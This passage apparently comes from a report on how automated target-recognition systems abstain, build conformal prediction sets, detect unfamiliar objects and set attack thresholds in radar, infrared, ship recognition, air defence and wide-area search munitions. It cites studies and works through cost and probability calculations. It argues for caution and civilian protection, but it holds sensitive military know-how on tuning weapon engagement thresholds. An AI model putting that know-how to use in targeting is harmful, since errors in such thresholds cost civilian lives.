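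A second look can greatly reduce how often a system abstains. Leap (2008), in *A Confidence Paradigm for Classification Systems*, reran Mark Friend's method on radar data. With one look, the software declared only 23–24% of cases. When it declared on familiar vehicles, it correctly labeled them hostile or friendly 95–96% of the time. With two looks, it declared every case and was still right 94–95% of the time. The looks were only about one degree apart, so such a large jump is surprising and may not carry over to other data.

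Leap also had to judge how much abstention a force would tolerate, since this cannot be determined from test data. His scoring scheme applies no penalty until the software abstains on more than 20% of cases. He considered letting the software declare at random, with a probability that rose with its confidence, but expected most users to dislike "rolling the dice".

The error rates in this research are out of date because the classifiers compared radar profiles with templates rather than using modern deep networks. But setting limits and then searching for an abstention region that meets them would work with any classifier that produces a score.

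### Lists of possible classes

The prediction sets that Chakravarthy and colleagues built for radar images tell an officer more than a bare abstention does, because they list the classes still in contention. A standard way to make such lists is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). In its most common form it works as follows:

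1. Engineers set aside labelled images that the network did not train on, say 999 of them.
2. They run the network on each image and record a misfit, often 1 minus the score for the true class.
3. They choose an acceptable miss rate, say 1%, and sort the misfits from smallest to largest. The 990th becomes the cut-off. In general, its position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of images and α is the miss rate.
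4. For each new image, the software calculates a misfit for every class and lists the classes whose misfit is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.96, so a class needs a score of at least 0.04 to stay on the list. The earlier image, with scores of 0.949 for a launcher, 0.047 for a fuel truck and 0.004 for a tank, would get the list "launcher or fuel truck". If the engineers accepted a 10% miss rate, the cut-off would be the 900th misfit. If that were 0.7, the list would contain only "launcher".

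The guarantee comes from ranking the misfits. If the new image is like the 999 held-out ones, the misfit of its true class is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. It therefore has at least a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, in which case the true class is on the list.

The guarantee requires only that the new and held-out cases be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probabilities. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) explains that the guarantee requires no assumptions about the network or its training data. A poor network therefore gets the same guarantee as a good one, but its lists are longer. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) notes that at 100% confidence the list contains every class and is useless.

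A list of possible labels can show an analyst what to check. In *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025), an aerial photograph of a traffic accident received both the "Fire" and "TrafficCollision" labels because the lighting made the scene resemble a fire.

For targeting, "launcher or tank" is less worrying than "launcher or fuel truck", because both of its classes are military equipment.

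A prediction set's miss rate is an average, so the rate can be higher for some lists than for others. Suppose the software produces lists for 1,000 vehicles and omits the true class from 10 of them, a miss rate of 1%. If 400 of the lists contain a single class and all 10 misses fall among those, the single-class answers are wrong 2.5% of the time. This is a danger because shorter lists are more likely to omit the true class, and officers are most likely to act on single-class answers.

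The misses could also fall mostly on one kind of vehicle. If 20 of the 1,000 vehicles were ambulances and the network had a class for them, "ambulance" could be missing from half of their lists without raising the overall miss rate above 1%. Engineers can prevent this by calculating a separate cut-off for each class, but with fewer than 99 held-out images of ambulances, they would have to include "ambulance" on every list to meet a 1% miss rate for that class.

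This guarantee does not hold if the sensor or terrain differs from that in the held-out images. Argüello Ron and colleagues set cut-offs for their robot's terrain classifier on simulated images and then tested it on real ones. Both standard conformal prediction and a version designed to correct for the shift from simulated to real images listed every terrain class for every patch of ground, so the lists always included the right class but gave the robot no information about which one it was.

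A third version, which adjusts the miss rate as results come in, did produce useful lists. But it needs the true class after each answer, which is seldom available in enemy territory.

### Hold fire, look again, ask or abort

An abstention protects people only if the rules for what follows prevent an attack. If the software cannot identify a vehicle and the staff have no other evidence that it is military, the presumption of civilian status requires them to hold fire. Other evidence, such as a scout's report that the vehicle has just launched a rocket, can settle the doubt. In air defence, however, an "unknown" label that would stop an attack under "weapons tight" might help to permit one under "weapons free", so designers cannot assume that abstaining is safe.

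If there is time to look again, the software can use the sequential probability ratio test to decide when to stop. Each look multiplies the odds that the vehicle is a launcher by some ratio, and the software multiplies these ratios together. It declares a launcher if the product reaches an upper limit, rules one out if the product falls to a lower limit, and otherwise looks again. For a false alarm rate of about 1% and a miss rate of about 5%, the limits are roughly 95 and 0.05. Three looks with a ratio of 5 each would bring the product to 125, enough to declare a launcher.

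In *Markov sequential pattern recognition*, a Sandia National Laboratories report, Koch, Haschke and Malone note that this test minimises the expected number of looks before a decision. They also adjust it for looks that are not independent. Two images from nearly the same angle may contain the same misleading shadow, and counting the second in full would make the software declare too soon. If the drone has to leave before the total reaches either limit, the vehicle remains unidentified.

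Passing the case to a person works better if that person knows why the software abstained. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, argues that an automated system must convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to the people fighting. A score of 0.5 might come from a clear image with features of both a launcher and a truck, or from an image of a vehicle hidden by cloud. A transferable belief model can distinguish these cases because it can assign belief to "launcher or truck" without dividing it between the two. Another pass may be enough for the hidden vehicle, but the ambiguous one probably needs a different kind of evidence, such as an intercepted signal.

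The people who review these cases also need enough time. If the software examines 10,000 vehicles and abstains on 20%, they have 2,000 to review, which takes more than 33 hours at one minute each.

A weapon already in flight may have no link to a person, so its designers have to decide in advance what it will do if it recognises nothing. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell releases two submunitions that scan the ground for armoured vehicles as they descend and destroy themselves if they find none. Brimstone missiles can also destroy themselves if they find no target in their assigned area. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions from its ban if, among other conditions, each submunition can detect and engage a single target and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features.

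Some weapons self-destruct both when their seeker finds no target and when it cannot tell whether it has found one, which is consistent with the presumption of civilian status. Falling debris or a failed fuse can still hurt people, and self-destruction does not protect a civilian truck that the seeker has mistaken for a tank. If designers instead programmed a missile to fly on to stored coordinates whenever its seeker found nothing, the missile would attack even though the seeker had not identified a target.

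An operator who must decide immediately can similarly undo the benefit of abstention. In the example with 1,000 answers and a threshold of 0.9, the software makes 80 mistakes and passes 500 cases to the operator. Suppose he has a few seconds for each case, sees only the same image and the software's best guess, and has to press "target" or "not a target". If he accepts every guess, he adds 177 mistakes, for a total of 257. That is the same total as without abstention, but those 500 cases would now be recorded as reviewed by a person.

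The operator needs a third button that leaves the vehicle unidentified, and if time runs out, the system should default to no attack. Holding fire usually does little harm when the vehicle is parked and a drone can keep watching it, but it can get people killed when the unidentified contact may be a missile heading for the crew.

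## Objects the system was not trained on

Abstention protects people only if the classifier's scores drop for objects it was not trained on, and often they do not. Softmax scores only compare the known classes with one another, and the earlier network for launchers, fuel trucks and tanks has no class for "none of these", so it could give a long, boxy city bus a launcher score of 0.95.

Training also does little to make the network learn what separates a launcher from a bus. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A network can distinguish cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning how cats differ from dogs, and this one represented the two animals in much the same way. A detector that relied on those representations was barely better than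 chance at separating dogs from the known classes.

Open-set recognition adds the option to reject an object as unknown rather than assign it to a known class. Many designs keep the ordinary classifier and add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which looks for inputs unlike the training data.

### New objects, new conditions and confusers

An ambulance and a snow-covered T-72 may both look unlike anything in the training data, but the system should reject the ambulance and still recognise the tank. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) formally distinguish the two cases in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*. The snow causes a covariate shift, in which the images change but the right label for any given image does not. The ambulance causes a semantic shift, in which the relation between images and labels changes, here because a new class has appeared. If a detector reports only that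 an image is unlike the training data, an officer cannot tell which shift has occurred.

A confuser is an object outside the target classes that resembles one of them to the sensor, such as a civilian crane truck that looks like a launcher on radar. Its class is new to the system, but its image may lie very close to the training images. A detector for unfamiliar objects therefore has the least evidence in the cases where a mistake is most likely to lead to a false attack.

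An object unknown to the system may be military. An enemy launcher that entered service after the training images were taken is unknown, and rejecting it is a miss. A civilian object can also be known, since engineers can train a network to recognise buses and ambulances. This is worth doing for common civilian vehicles, but nobody can list every object that might appear in a war zone.

### How detectors look for unknowns

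The simplest detector of unknown objects applies Chow's rule, rejecting any object whose top softmax score falls below a threshold. This works when the network spreads its scores for an unfamiliar object across several classes, but it accepts the bus with a launcher score of 0.95. It also rejects familiar objects that are hard to tell apart. A half-hidden tank might score 0.5 for T-62 and 0.5 for T-72, although the network was trained on both. Li and colleagues found a similar problem in ordinary photographs, where detectors had trouble separating known images that contained several objects from unknown ones.

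The energy score uses the logits before softmax turns them into shares. *Deep Metric Learning-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2024) describes it as the logarithm of the summed exponentials, scaled by a temperature T:

energy score = T × log[exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

With T = 1 and the earlier launcher image's logits of 5, 2 and −0.5, the energy score is 5.05. If every logit were ten lower, the softmax scores would stay the same but the energy score would fall to −4.95. A threshold on the energy score can therefore reject an object that fits every class badly. It fails to reject an object that produces one large logit, such as a bus with enough of the features that the network associates with launchers.

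Other detectors measure distance. Just before its last layer, a network reduces each image to a list of numbers, its features. The Mahalanobis distance D compares these with the average features of each class:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the image's features, μ is their average for one class, and Σ is a measure of how much the features vary and how they vary together. The detector rejects the image if even the nearest class is too far away. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. If launchers average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an image with a value of 16 has a D of 3. Another version measures the distance to the nearest individual training images.

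Distance detectors miss objects whose features overlap with those of a known class, as the dogs' features overlapped with the cats'. Irrelevant features also make the distance measurement less reliable. Li and colleagues kept only the features that best distinguished a particular set of unknown objects from the known classes, which improved the Mahalanobis detector by more than ten percentage points on average. But each set of unknown objects needed different features, so engineers cannot choose them without knowing which objects the system will encounter.

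OpenMax uses distance to adjust the logits of the most likely classes. The farther the image lies from a class's average, the more of that class's logit OpenMax moves to an extra class, "unknown". Suppose the launcher image lies so far from the average launcher that OpenMax keeps only 40% of its logit of 5. The launcher's logit becomes 2 and the other 3 goes to "unknown". If the fuel truck and tank keep their logits, softmax then gives "unknown" a score of 0.57 and the launcher 0.21. A confuser that lies close to the average launcher loses little of its launcher logit, so the system still accepts it as a launcher. *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data* (Warner and Patel, 2024) found that two methods based on binary classifiers were better than OpenMax at identifying unknown images when sorting ships from clutter in satellite photographs.

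Engineers can also show the network outliers during training. In outlier exposure, the usual penalty for known images gains a second term for images from outside the classes:

penalty = −log p(correct class) + α × [−(1/K) × Σ log p(class)]

The sum runs over all K known classes, and α sets how much the outliers count. The second term is smallest when the network gives every class the same score, so training on an outlier image of a bus pushes the three-class network towards a score of one third for each class. Li and colleagues found that this helped to detect new classes in most of their tests, but cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known classes. A network trained this way might reject more buses but recognise fewer tanks in snow.

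An "other" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in "other", but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. A network trained to recognise launchers, with buses as examples of "other", could fail on crane trucks for the same reason.

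### What a good average can hide

Testers usually report how well a system separates known objects from unknown ones as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) explains this as the probability that an image of a known object gets a higher "known" score than an image of an unknown one. If the AUROC is below 0.5, unknown objects tend to get higher "known" scores than known objects do.

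AUROC averages over all the unknowns in the test, so a high score on easy ones can hide a low score on difficult ones. Suppose the unknowns are 950 images of trees, rocks and buildings and 50 of civilian trucks that look like launchers. If the detector has an AUROC of 0.99 on the first group and 0.5 on the trucks, the combined figure is 0.97. The detector would be useless at protecting the trucks, but a test report that gave only the combined figure would not show this.

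Another common measure is the share of unknown images that get through when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known images. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using detectors based on the networks' scores. On average, more than 60% of the unknown images got through. In a district with 50 launchers and 950 vehicles of unfamiliar types, a detector with those rates would pass about 48 launchers and 570 other vehicles. The classifier would have to give each of those 570 vehicles a label from its list, though it would not label them all as launchers.

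Detectors also often miss modest changes in conditions. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports that detectors added to a trained network performed close to chance on small covariate shifts and mostly reached an AUROC of 0.74–0.76 on larger ones.

*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) proposes a measure aimed at confusers. It counts how many unknown images the detector accepts among those to which the classifier gave a confidence of at least 0.9. The table gives the results on 49,000 deliberately difficult unknown photographs from ImageNet, with each detector at its usual threshold.

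| Detector | AUROC | All unknowns accepted | High-confidence unknowns accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.85 | 22% | 76% |
| Energy score | 0.90 | 19% | 58% |

The measure is somewhat unfair to the softmax detector because it selects the unknown objects that softmax gets wrong. But an officer would see those same objects on the screen with a high confidence beside them, and the energy score accepted most of them despite its respectable AUROC.

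A better network did not solve the problem of accepting unknown objects. Chen and colleagues replaced an older network with a stronger one and tested both on photographs of aircraft, with half of the aircraft models known and half unknown. The softmax version accepted and correctly classified 50% of the known aircraft, up from 10%, but it also accepted 87% of the high-confidence unknowns, up from 48%.

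Their own detector tests whether there is enough evidence to assign the object to the proposed class. It checks whether the image is close to training examples of that class, whether it is much closer to them than to examples of other classes, whether most of its nearest neighbours belong to that class, and whether that class's average is clearly the nearest. It uses the weakest of these four results, so a strong result on one check can't make up for failing another. It combines this result with a measure of how well the image fits the training data as a whole.

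On the aircraft, this cut the share of high-confidence unknowns accepted to 7%, compared with 33% for a softmax threshold, but both rejected 70% of the known aircraft. A commander hunting launchers would probably not accept a detector that rejected 70% of them, though it might be tolerable for a first search that people then check.

### Radar tests on MSTAR and SAMPLE

Much public research on radar recognition uses MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a US data set from the mid-1990s. According to Zhou and colleagues, it has 14,557 images taken from aircraft at a resolution of about 0.3 metres. Its ten vehicles include tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a self-propelled howitzer, a military truck and a bulldozer, but no bus or ambulance. Classifiers now do so well on it that a high score no longer shows much.

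SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment), released in 2019, pairs 1,345 of these real images with simulated images of the same vehicles at the same angles. Simulation is useful to armed forces because they cannot photograph every enemy vehicle, or every confuser, from every direction.

In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, Lee and Kim (2024) showed how much a result can depend on which vehicles are unknown. They trained a network on five MSTAR vehicles, treated the other five as unknown and tested it on 3,502 images. A softmax threshold separated the two groups fairly well. When they swapped the groups, the separation became much worse, so testing only the first arrangement would have overstated how well the detector worked. The best threshold hardly changed between the two arrangements.

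In a US Air Force study of confusers, Flynn and colleagues extended SAMPLE with more MSTAR vehicles and divided the classes into three groups: ten mission targets for the network to recognise, three "in-library" confusers for it to learn to reject, and "out-of-library" confusers that appeared only in the test. Their training method is a form of outlier exposure with a penalty based on the size of the features (the square root of the sum of their squares). The penalty pushes this size towards zero for confusers and above 50 for mission targets. The system then rejects any image whose feature size is below a threshold.

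| Training images | Networks | AUROC | Accuracy on mission targets alone | Accuracy including confusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 1 | 0.82 | 43% | 41% |
| Simulated only | 25, averaged | 0.80 | 35% | 32% |
| Simulated plus 250 real | 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 71% |
| Simulated plus 250 real | 25, averaged | 0.95 | 92% | 74% |

A small number of real images made a large difference. Averaging 25 networks helped only when they had been trained on some real images, and otherwise made the results slightly worse. The last row is the most useful for a commander. Once the system had to apply a threshold and reject confusers, it was wrong about a quarter of the time, despite an AUROC of 0.95. Flynn and colleagues attribute much of the drop in performance to confusers that the system labelled as one of just two mission targets. If one of those two were a launcher, false attacks would be concentrated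 on whatever civilian vehicle resembled it.

The opposite problem is a detector that flags objects the network can recognise. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained networks on simulated SAMPLE images with heavy noise added. They flagged an image as unfamiliar if it lay too far from its nearest neighbour in the training data, and they set the threshold to flag about 1% of images like those used in training. The table gives the range across the four networks they studied closely.

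| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without the added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, at similar radar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a much steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | no correct class |

The detector flagged every photograph, but photographs look nothing like radar images. On known vehicles, its warnings did not reliably indicate whether the label was right. At the steeper angle, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate, although that test had only 114 images of two vehicles.

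On the real images at similar angles, the networks misclassified flagged images more often than unflagged ones, so the warning was somewhat informative. But the least accurate network left 939 of these images unflagged and misclassified about 220 of those. An officer should therefore not treat the lack of a warning as evidence that the label is correct.

### Civilian vehicles in infrared

An infrared data set that the US Army provided for developing recognition software covers 11 types of vehicle, including civilian ones such as a pickup truck and an SUV. *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery* (Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) used it to test a design with two networks. The first classifies the vehicle. The second produces its own score for each class. The system compares that score with the typical scores for the class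 and multiplies it by the first network's probability for the class. If the highest product is below a threshold, the system rejects the vehicle as unknown. Neither network is trained on unknown vehicles.

They divided the vehicles in three ways and compared the design with, among others, a well-trained ordinary classifier:

| Known vehicles | Unknown vehicles | AUROC, two networks | AUROC, ordinary classifier |
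|---|---|---|---|
| Seven military types | Pickup, SUV, T-72, anti-aircraft gun | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Tracked | Wheeled, including pickup and SUV | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Wheeled, including pickup and SUV | Tracked | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The second network clearly helped, especially when the ordinary classifier was close to chance. An AUROC of 0.79 still means that in about one in five comparisons between an unknown wheeled vehicle and a known tracked one, the system rated the unknown vehicle as more familiar.

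Cuellar and colleagues do not give results for individual vehicles. The 0.90 in the first row could come from rejecting nearly every pickup and SUV while accepting many T-72s, or from the reverse. The difference would matter to people driving pickups. The classifier also identified only 83% of the known vehicles correctly in that test, so some errors would remain even if the detector were perfect.

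Earlier research had found that more accurate classifiers are generally better at rejecting unknown objects. Here, replacing the basic network with a more advanced one raised accuracy slightly, to 84%, but lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.82. Buyers therefore cannot use a high accuracy figure to predict how a system will treat vehicles it was not trained on.

### Ships seen from space

Ship recognition is a useful comparison because results are available separately for each type of unknown vessel. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) used radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels from two satellite collections, FUSARShip, with a resolution of about 1.5 metres, and OpenSARShip, with a resolution of about 20 metres. They added a small classifier to each of six large networks already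 trained on other images, and removed one type of ship at a time from the training data.

The table shows the AUROC for detecting the missing type, and each figure comes from whichever of the six networks did best. The distance detector measures how far an image lies from the nearest class average.

| Missing type | FUSARShip, softmax | FUSARShip, distance | OpenSARShip, softmax | OpenSARShip, distance |
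|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo ship | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Fishing vessel | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Tanker | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

The distance detector was very good at detecting tankers in one collection and no better than chance in the other. A navy that tested it only on FUSARShip tankers would have been badly misled. These figures are also optimistic, because a force would have to choose one network before knowing which types it would meet. The network that scored 0.88 was the least reliable of the six at classifying the three types when trained on all of them.

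Awais and colleagues tried another popular method that runs the classifier several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. Its performance stayed close to chance throughout. They switched off parts of only the small added classifier, so varying the whole network might still work better.

Average accuracy also hid a failure on ship classes the network had been trained on. One network trained on OpenSARShip classified about 64.5% of the FUSARShip images correctly, but it labelled almost every vessel a cargo ship, and cargo ships made up about 64% of the collection. It recognised no tankers and 0.3% of the fishing vessels. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for each class, was 33.3%, the same as guessing among three classes.

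None of the vessels was a warship, so the study can't show how often a detector would mistake a fishing boat for a patrol boat. But its results for one type of civilian vessel were a poor guide to its results for another, even with the same satellite and software.

### Camouflage and decoys

Opponents can make objects look unfamiliar or falsely familiar. Camouflage changes how a known object appears to a sensor, so the classifier may miss it or the detector may reject it. A decoy is an intentional confuser, and a detector will accept a well-made one as known with more confidence than a crude one. Firing at a decoy wastes a weapon and can kill people nearby.

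When the system rejects an object, the staff cannot tell from the rejection alone whether it is a camouflaged launcher, a new enemy vehicle or a civilian one. They should not treat unfamiliarity as a sign of hostile intent, since a civilian vehicle with an unusual load can look just as unfamiliar as a new enemy vehicle.

### Familiar objects whose status has changed

All these detectors compare an image with other images, so they can't detect a change that leaves the image the same. If a barracks becomes a school and the image doesn't change, it gives the same features, logits and distance from the training data as before. The school therefore gets the same score as the barracks, and no threshold can separate them.

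Tamang and colleagues include this case in their definition of semantic shift, in which the right label can change even if the distribution of images does not. The effect on a recogniser depends on its classes. If they are types of object, such as "T-72" or "large building", the label is still correct, and the mistake is to assume that the object may still be attacked. If the classes are "target" and "not target", the label becomes wrong, and the detector will still classify the image as familiar.

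People can also lose or regain protection without looking any different. A soldier lying still may be taking cover or may be badly wounded, and attacking him is lawful only in the first case. A tank may look the same after its crew has agreed by radio to surrender. Some changes are visible, such as raised hands, a white flag or a new playground beside a former barracks. Engineers could train software to look for these signs, but surrender and schools would then be classes it was trained to recognise. An OOD detector might flag the playground as unusual without indicating that children now use the building.

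The staff therefore need recent, dated information about who is using a building or vehicle. At Minab, where the maps did not yet show the school, a detector could have correctly classified the building as similar to those in the training data.

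## How to set the threshold

How high a recogniser's threshold should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, so no test of the recogniser can determine it. The calculation starts from p, the probability that an object is a lawful target. The staff can use a raw confidence score as p only after correcting it for the base rate and allowing for what the image cannot show.

### The costs of two mistakes

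Call the cost of a false attack W and the cost of sparing a real target M, measured in the same unit. An attack is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × W. Sparing the object is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × M. Attacking costs no more than sparing when

p ≥ W / (W + M)

If W is 100 and M is 10, the threshold is 100/110, or about 0.91. For a vehicle identified with 0.95 confidence, attacking has an expected loss of 5 and sparing it has an expected loss of 9.5. At 0.85 confidence, the expected losses are 15 and 8.5, so the crew should hold fire.

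The threshold depends only on how bad a false attack is relative to a miss. It is 0.5 if they are equally bad and 0.99 if a false attack is 100 times as bad. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same formula to cybersecurity alerts, in place of the usual threshold of 0.5.

The formula also gives the ratio of W to M that a threshold t implies, which is t/(1 − t). A commander who sets the threshold at 0.9 is therefore treating a false attack as nine times as bad as a miss, even if no one has said so.

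### Adding the option to wait

Chow's rule for abstaining comes from giving the third option a cost of its own. Let D be the cost of waiting for another look. Attacking is at least as good as waiting when (1 − p) × W is no more than D, and sparing is at least as good when p × M is no more than D. The rule is therefore:

- attack if p ≥ 1 − D/W
- spare if p ≤ D/M
- otherwise wait

With W at 100, M at 10 and D at 1, the threshold for attacking rises from 0.91 to 0.99. The vehicle at 0.95 now gets another look, because waiting has a loss of 1 and attacking has an expected loss of 5. Waiting is worthwhile only while D is below W × M/(W + M), which is about 9.1 here. Above that, the earlier single-threshold rule applies.

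| Situation (invented costs) | W | M | D | Attack at or above | Spare at or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked launcher, no second look possible | 100 | 10 | – | 0.91 | anything lower |
| Parked launcher, drone overhead | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Launcher preparing to leave | 100 | 10 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Possible incoming missile, no time to wait | 100 | 100 | – | 0.50 | anything lower |

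Schmitt argues that attackers may accept more uncertainty as a target's value rises. Chow's rule supports this when waiting might let the target escape, but not when the attacker can easily look again, because M does not appear in the formula for the upper threshold. A 5% chance of losing a target worth 100 adds about 5 to D, which lowers the threshold from 0.99 to about 0.94. The same chance of losing a target worth 10 lowers it only to about 0.985.

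Urgency is therefore a reason to lower the threshold for some targets but not others. In April 2026, General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets struck in Iran had emerged in real time, LatestLY reported. The other 9,000 or so were presumably on a list beforehand, so it would be harder to argue that there was no time to check most of them again.

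D must include the harm from mistakes made after a case is passed on, as well as the minutes lost. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026), which uses a similar calculation for robots, assumes a fixed penalty for passing a case on and ignores those later mistakes. If reviewers would wrongly attack in 2% of cases, D rises by 2 when W is 100. Because the review is then less useful, the threshold for attacking at once falls from 0.99 to 0.97.

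Overconfidence lowers the effective threshold without anyone choosing to lower it. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that overstating every probability by a fixed amount has the same effect as lowering the threshold by that amount, and that the expected loss grows with the bias. If probabilities run 0.05 too high, a threshold of 0.99 allows attacks on vehicles whose true probability of being a target is 0.94. Attacking one of those vehicles has an expected loss of 6, compared with 1 for waiting.

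### Whether any threshold is high enough

Engineers can also choose a threshold directly from test results. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* does this by multiplying the number of wrong answers by a penalty for errors, adding the number of withheld answers multiplied by a penalty for deferring, and taking the threshold with the lowest total. In the earlier table of 1,000 invented answers, the software should answer every case if the penalty for an error is twice the penalty for deferring. The best threshold in the table is 0.8 if the error penalty is three times as large, and 0.9 if it is four times as large.

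If an error is 100 times as bad as waiting, no threshold in the table is good enough. Even at 0.9, the 80 wrong answers and 500 withheld ones are together as bad as 8,500 waits, while waiting on every case would mean only 1,000. The software's most confident answers are wrong 16% of the time, so a force that weighs errors this way could use it to decide where to look but should not attack on the basis of its declarations.

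*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, to apply Chow's rule, the software only has to determine which side of a threshold p falls on. If the crew will wait whether p for a vehicle is 0.3 or 0.6, the software doesn't have to distinguish between the two values. Calibration therefore matters most close to the thresholds.

The rule does not cover unfamiliar objects, so a detector has to reject them first. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) treats unfamiliarity as a separate reason to abstain.

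### Why the answer differs in air defence

In air defence, a miss may kill people, including the crew, and the contact may arrive before anyone can look again. With M at 100 and no time to wait, the threshold is 0.5. The same force can therefore require 0.99 for a parked launcher and 0.5 for a possible missile without valuing civilian lives differently, since W is 100 in both cases.

That low figure is easy to misuse. It applies to the actual probability that a contact is hostile, and because most aircraft near a busy air route are civilian, it takes strong evidence to raise that probability even to 0.5. The figure also assumes that there is really no time to wait. O'Connor recounts that investigations of the *Vincennes* shootdown blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. An overwhelmed crew may overestimate both the threat and the urgency, and each mistake makes firing look more justified.

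The formula also sets no lower limit on the threshold. If M were 1,000, the threshold would be 0.09, and a crew could fire at a contact that was ten times as likely to be an airliner as a missile. Haque found the same weakness in balancing approaches to the law. A force that uses the formula also needs a fixed minimum threshold, and should use the formula only to raise the threshold above that minimum.

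### Limits in place of costs

Many engineers avoid W and M by using the Neyman–Pearson approach. TU Berlin's *Neyman-Pearson and the ROC* explains that the designer fixes the maximum tolerable false alarm rate, then finds the detector with the highest detection rate within that limit. This requires neither costs nor a base rate, which is an advantage in war, where nobody knows the base rate.

A Neyman–Pearson threshold limits the false alarm rate but not the number of false alarms, which grows with the number of harmless vehicles the software examines. It also stays the same when targets become rarer, whereas the cost formula's threshold rises. If a false attack is ten times as bad as a miss, the cost formula requires that a launcher be 40 times as likely as another vehicle to produce the image when launchers are 20% of the vehicles, and 990 times as likely when they are 1%.

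*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) instead describes a limit on the error rate among the answers the software gives. Laine and Bauer also describe such a limit.

The natural limit for a weapon that searches by itself is on the chance that it attacks the wrong object at some point during its flight. In *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005) applied this limit to a munition with one warhead that flies over an area and attacks the first object its sensor declares a target. They maximised the chance of attacking a real target while keeping the chance of a false attack below a set maximum. The table shows three invented searches, each with one threshold for the whole flight.

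| Search | Expected false targets in the area | Real target attacked, no limit | False attack, no limit | Limit on false attack | Real target attacked, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target, equally likely to be anywhere | 25 | 53.5% | 31.8% | 20% | 48.3% |
| About five targets, scattered | 50 | 79.3% | 16.1% | 10% | 71.1% |
| One target near a reported position | about 390 | 61.5% | 38.5% | 20% | 5.7% |

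In the first search, the limit reduces false attacks by about 12 percentage points and successful ones by only about 5. In the third, the same limit makes the weapon almost useless, because the munition spirals outward from the reported position until it is far beyond anywhere the target is likely to be. A single threshold has to be strict enough for all 390 or so false targets along the way.

Varying the threshold during the flight helps greatly in that case, because the munition can search near the reported position and then stop looking. In the other two searches, varying the threshold improves the result by less than 4%. When a strict threshold seems to worsen the result too much, a planner should therefore first check whether the search area is too large.

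Kish and colleagues also found that when nothing limits false attacks, the best threshold in the first two searches falls as the flight goes on, until the munition attacks any object it meets. They call this a "go for broke" tactic. In their model, an unused munition has no value and a false attack carries no penalty, so towards the end of the flight there is no reason to withhold an attack.

The 20% limit applies to all flights, including those that end without an attack, so in the first search about 29% of the attacks that do happen would be false. The model also gives an attack on a rock the same weight as an attack on a bus, so a planner would want a separate and much lower limit for occupied civilian vehicles. The calculation requires the density of real and false targets, which in this model comes from intelligence on the enemy's forces.

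*Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic* (Rosario, 2007) extended this work with a curve that gives the most target attacks achievable at each permitted level of false attacks. The curve lets whoever sets the limit on false attacks see in advance how much a stricter limit would reduce attacks on targets.

### What a standard for each target leaves out

All these thresholds apply to one object or one flight. A force that never attacks below 0.99 confidence can still make many false attacks if it attacks often enough. If one target in a hundred were wrong, the 13,000 strikes on Iran in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) would include 130 on wrong targets. That rate is hypothetical, and the real one, in Iran or any other war, could be higher or lower.

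| Share of targets wrong | False attacks in 1,000 strikes | False attacks in 13,000 strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 1,300 |
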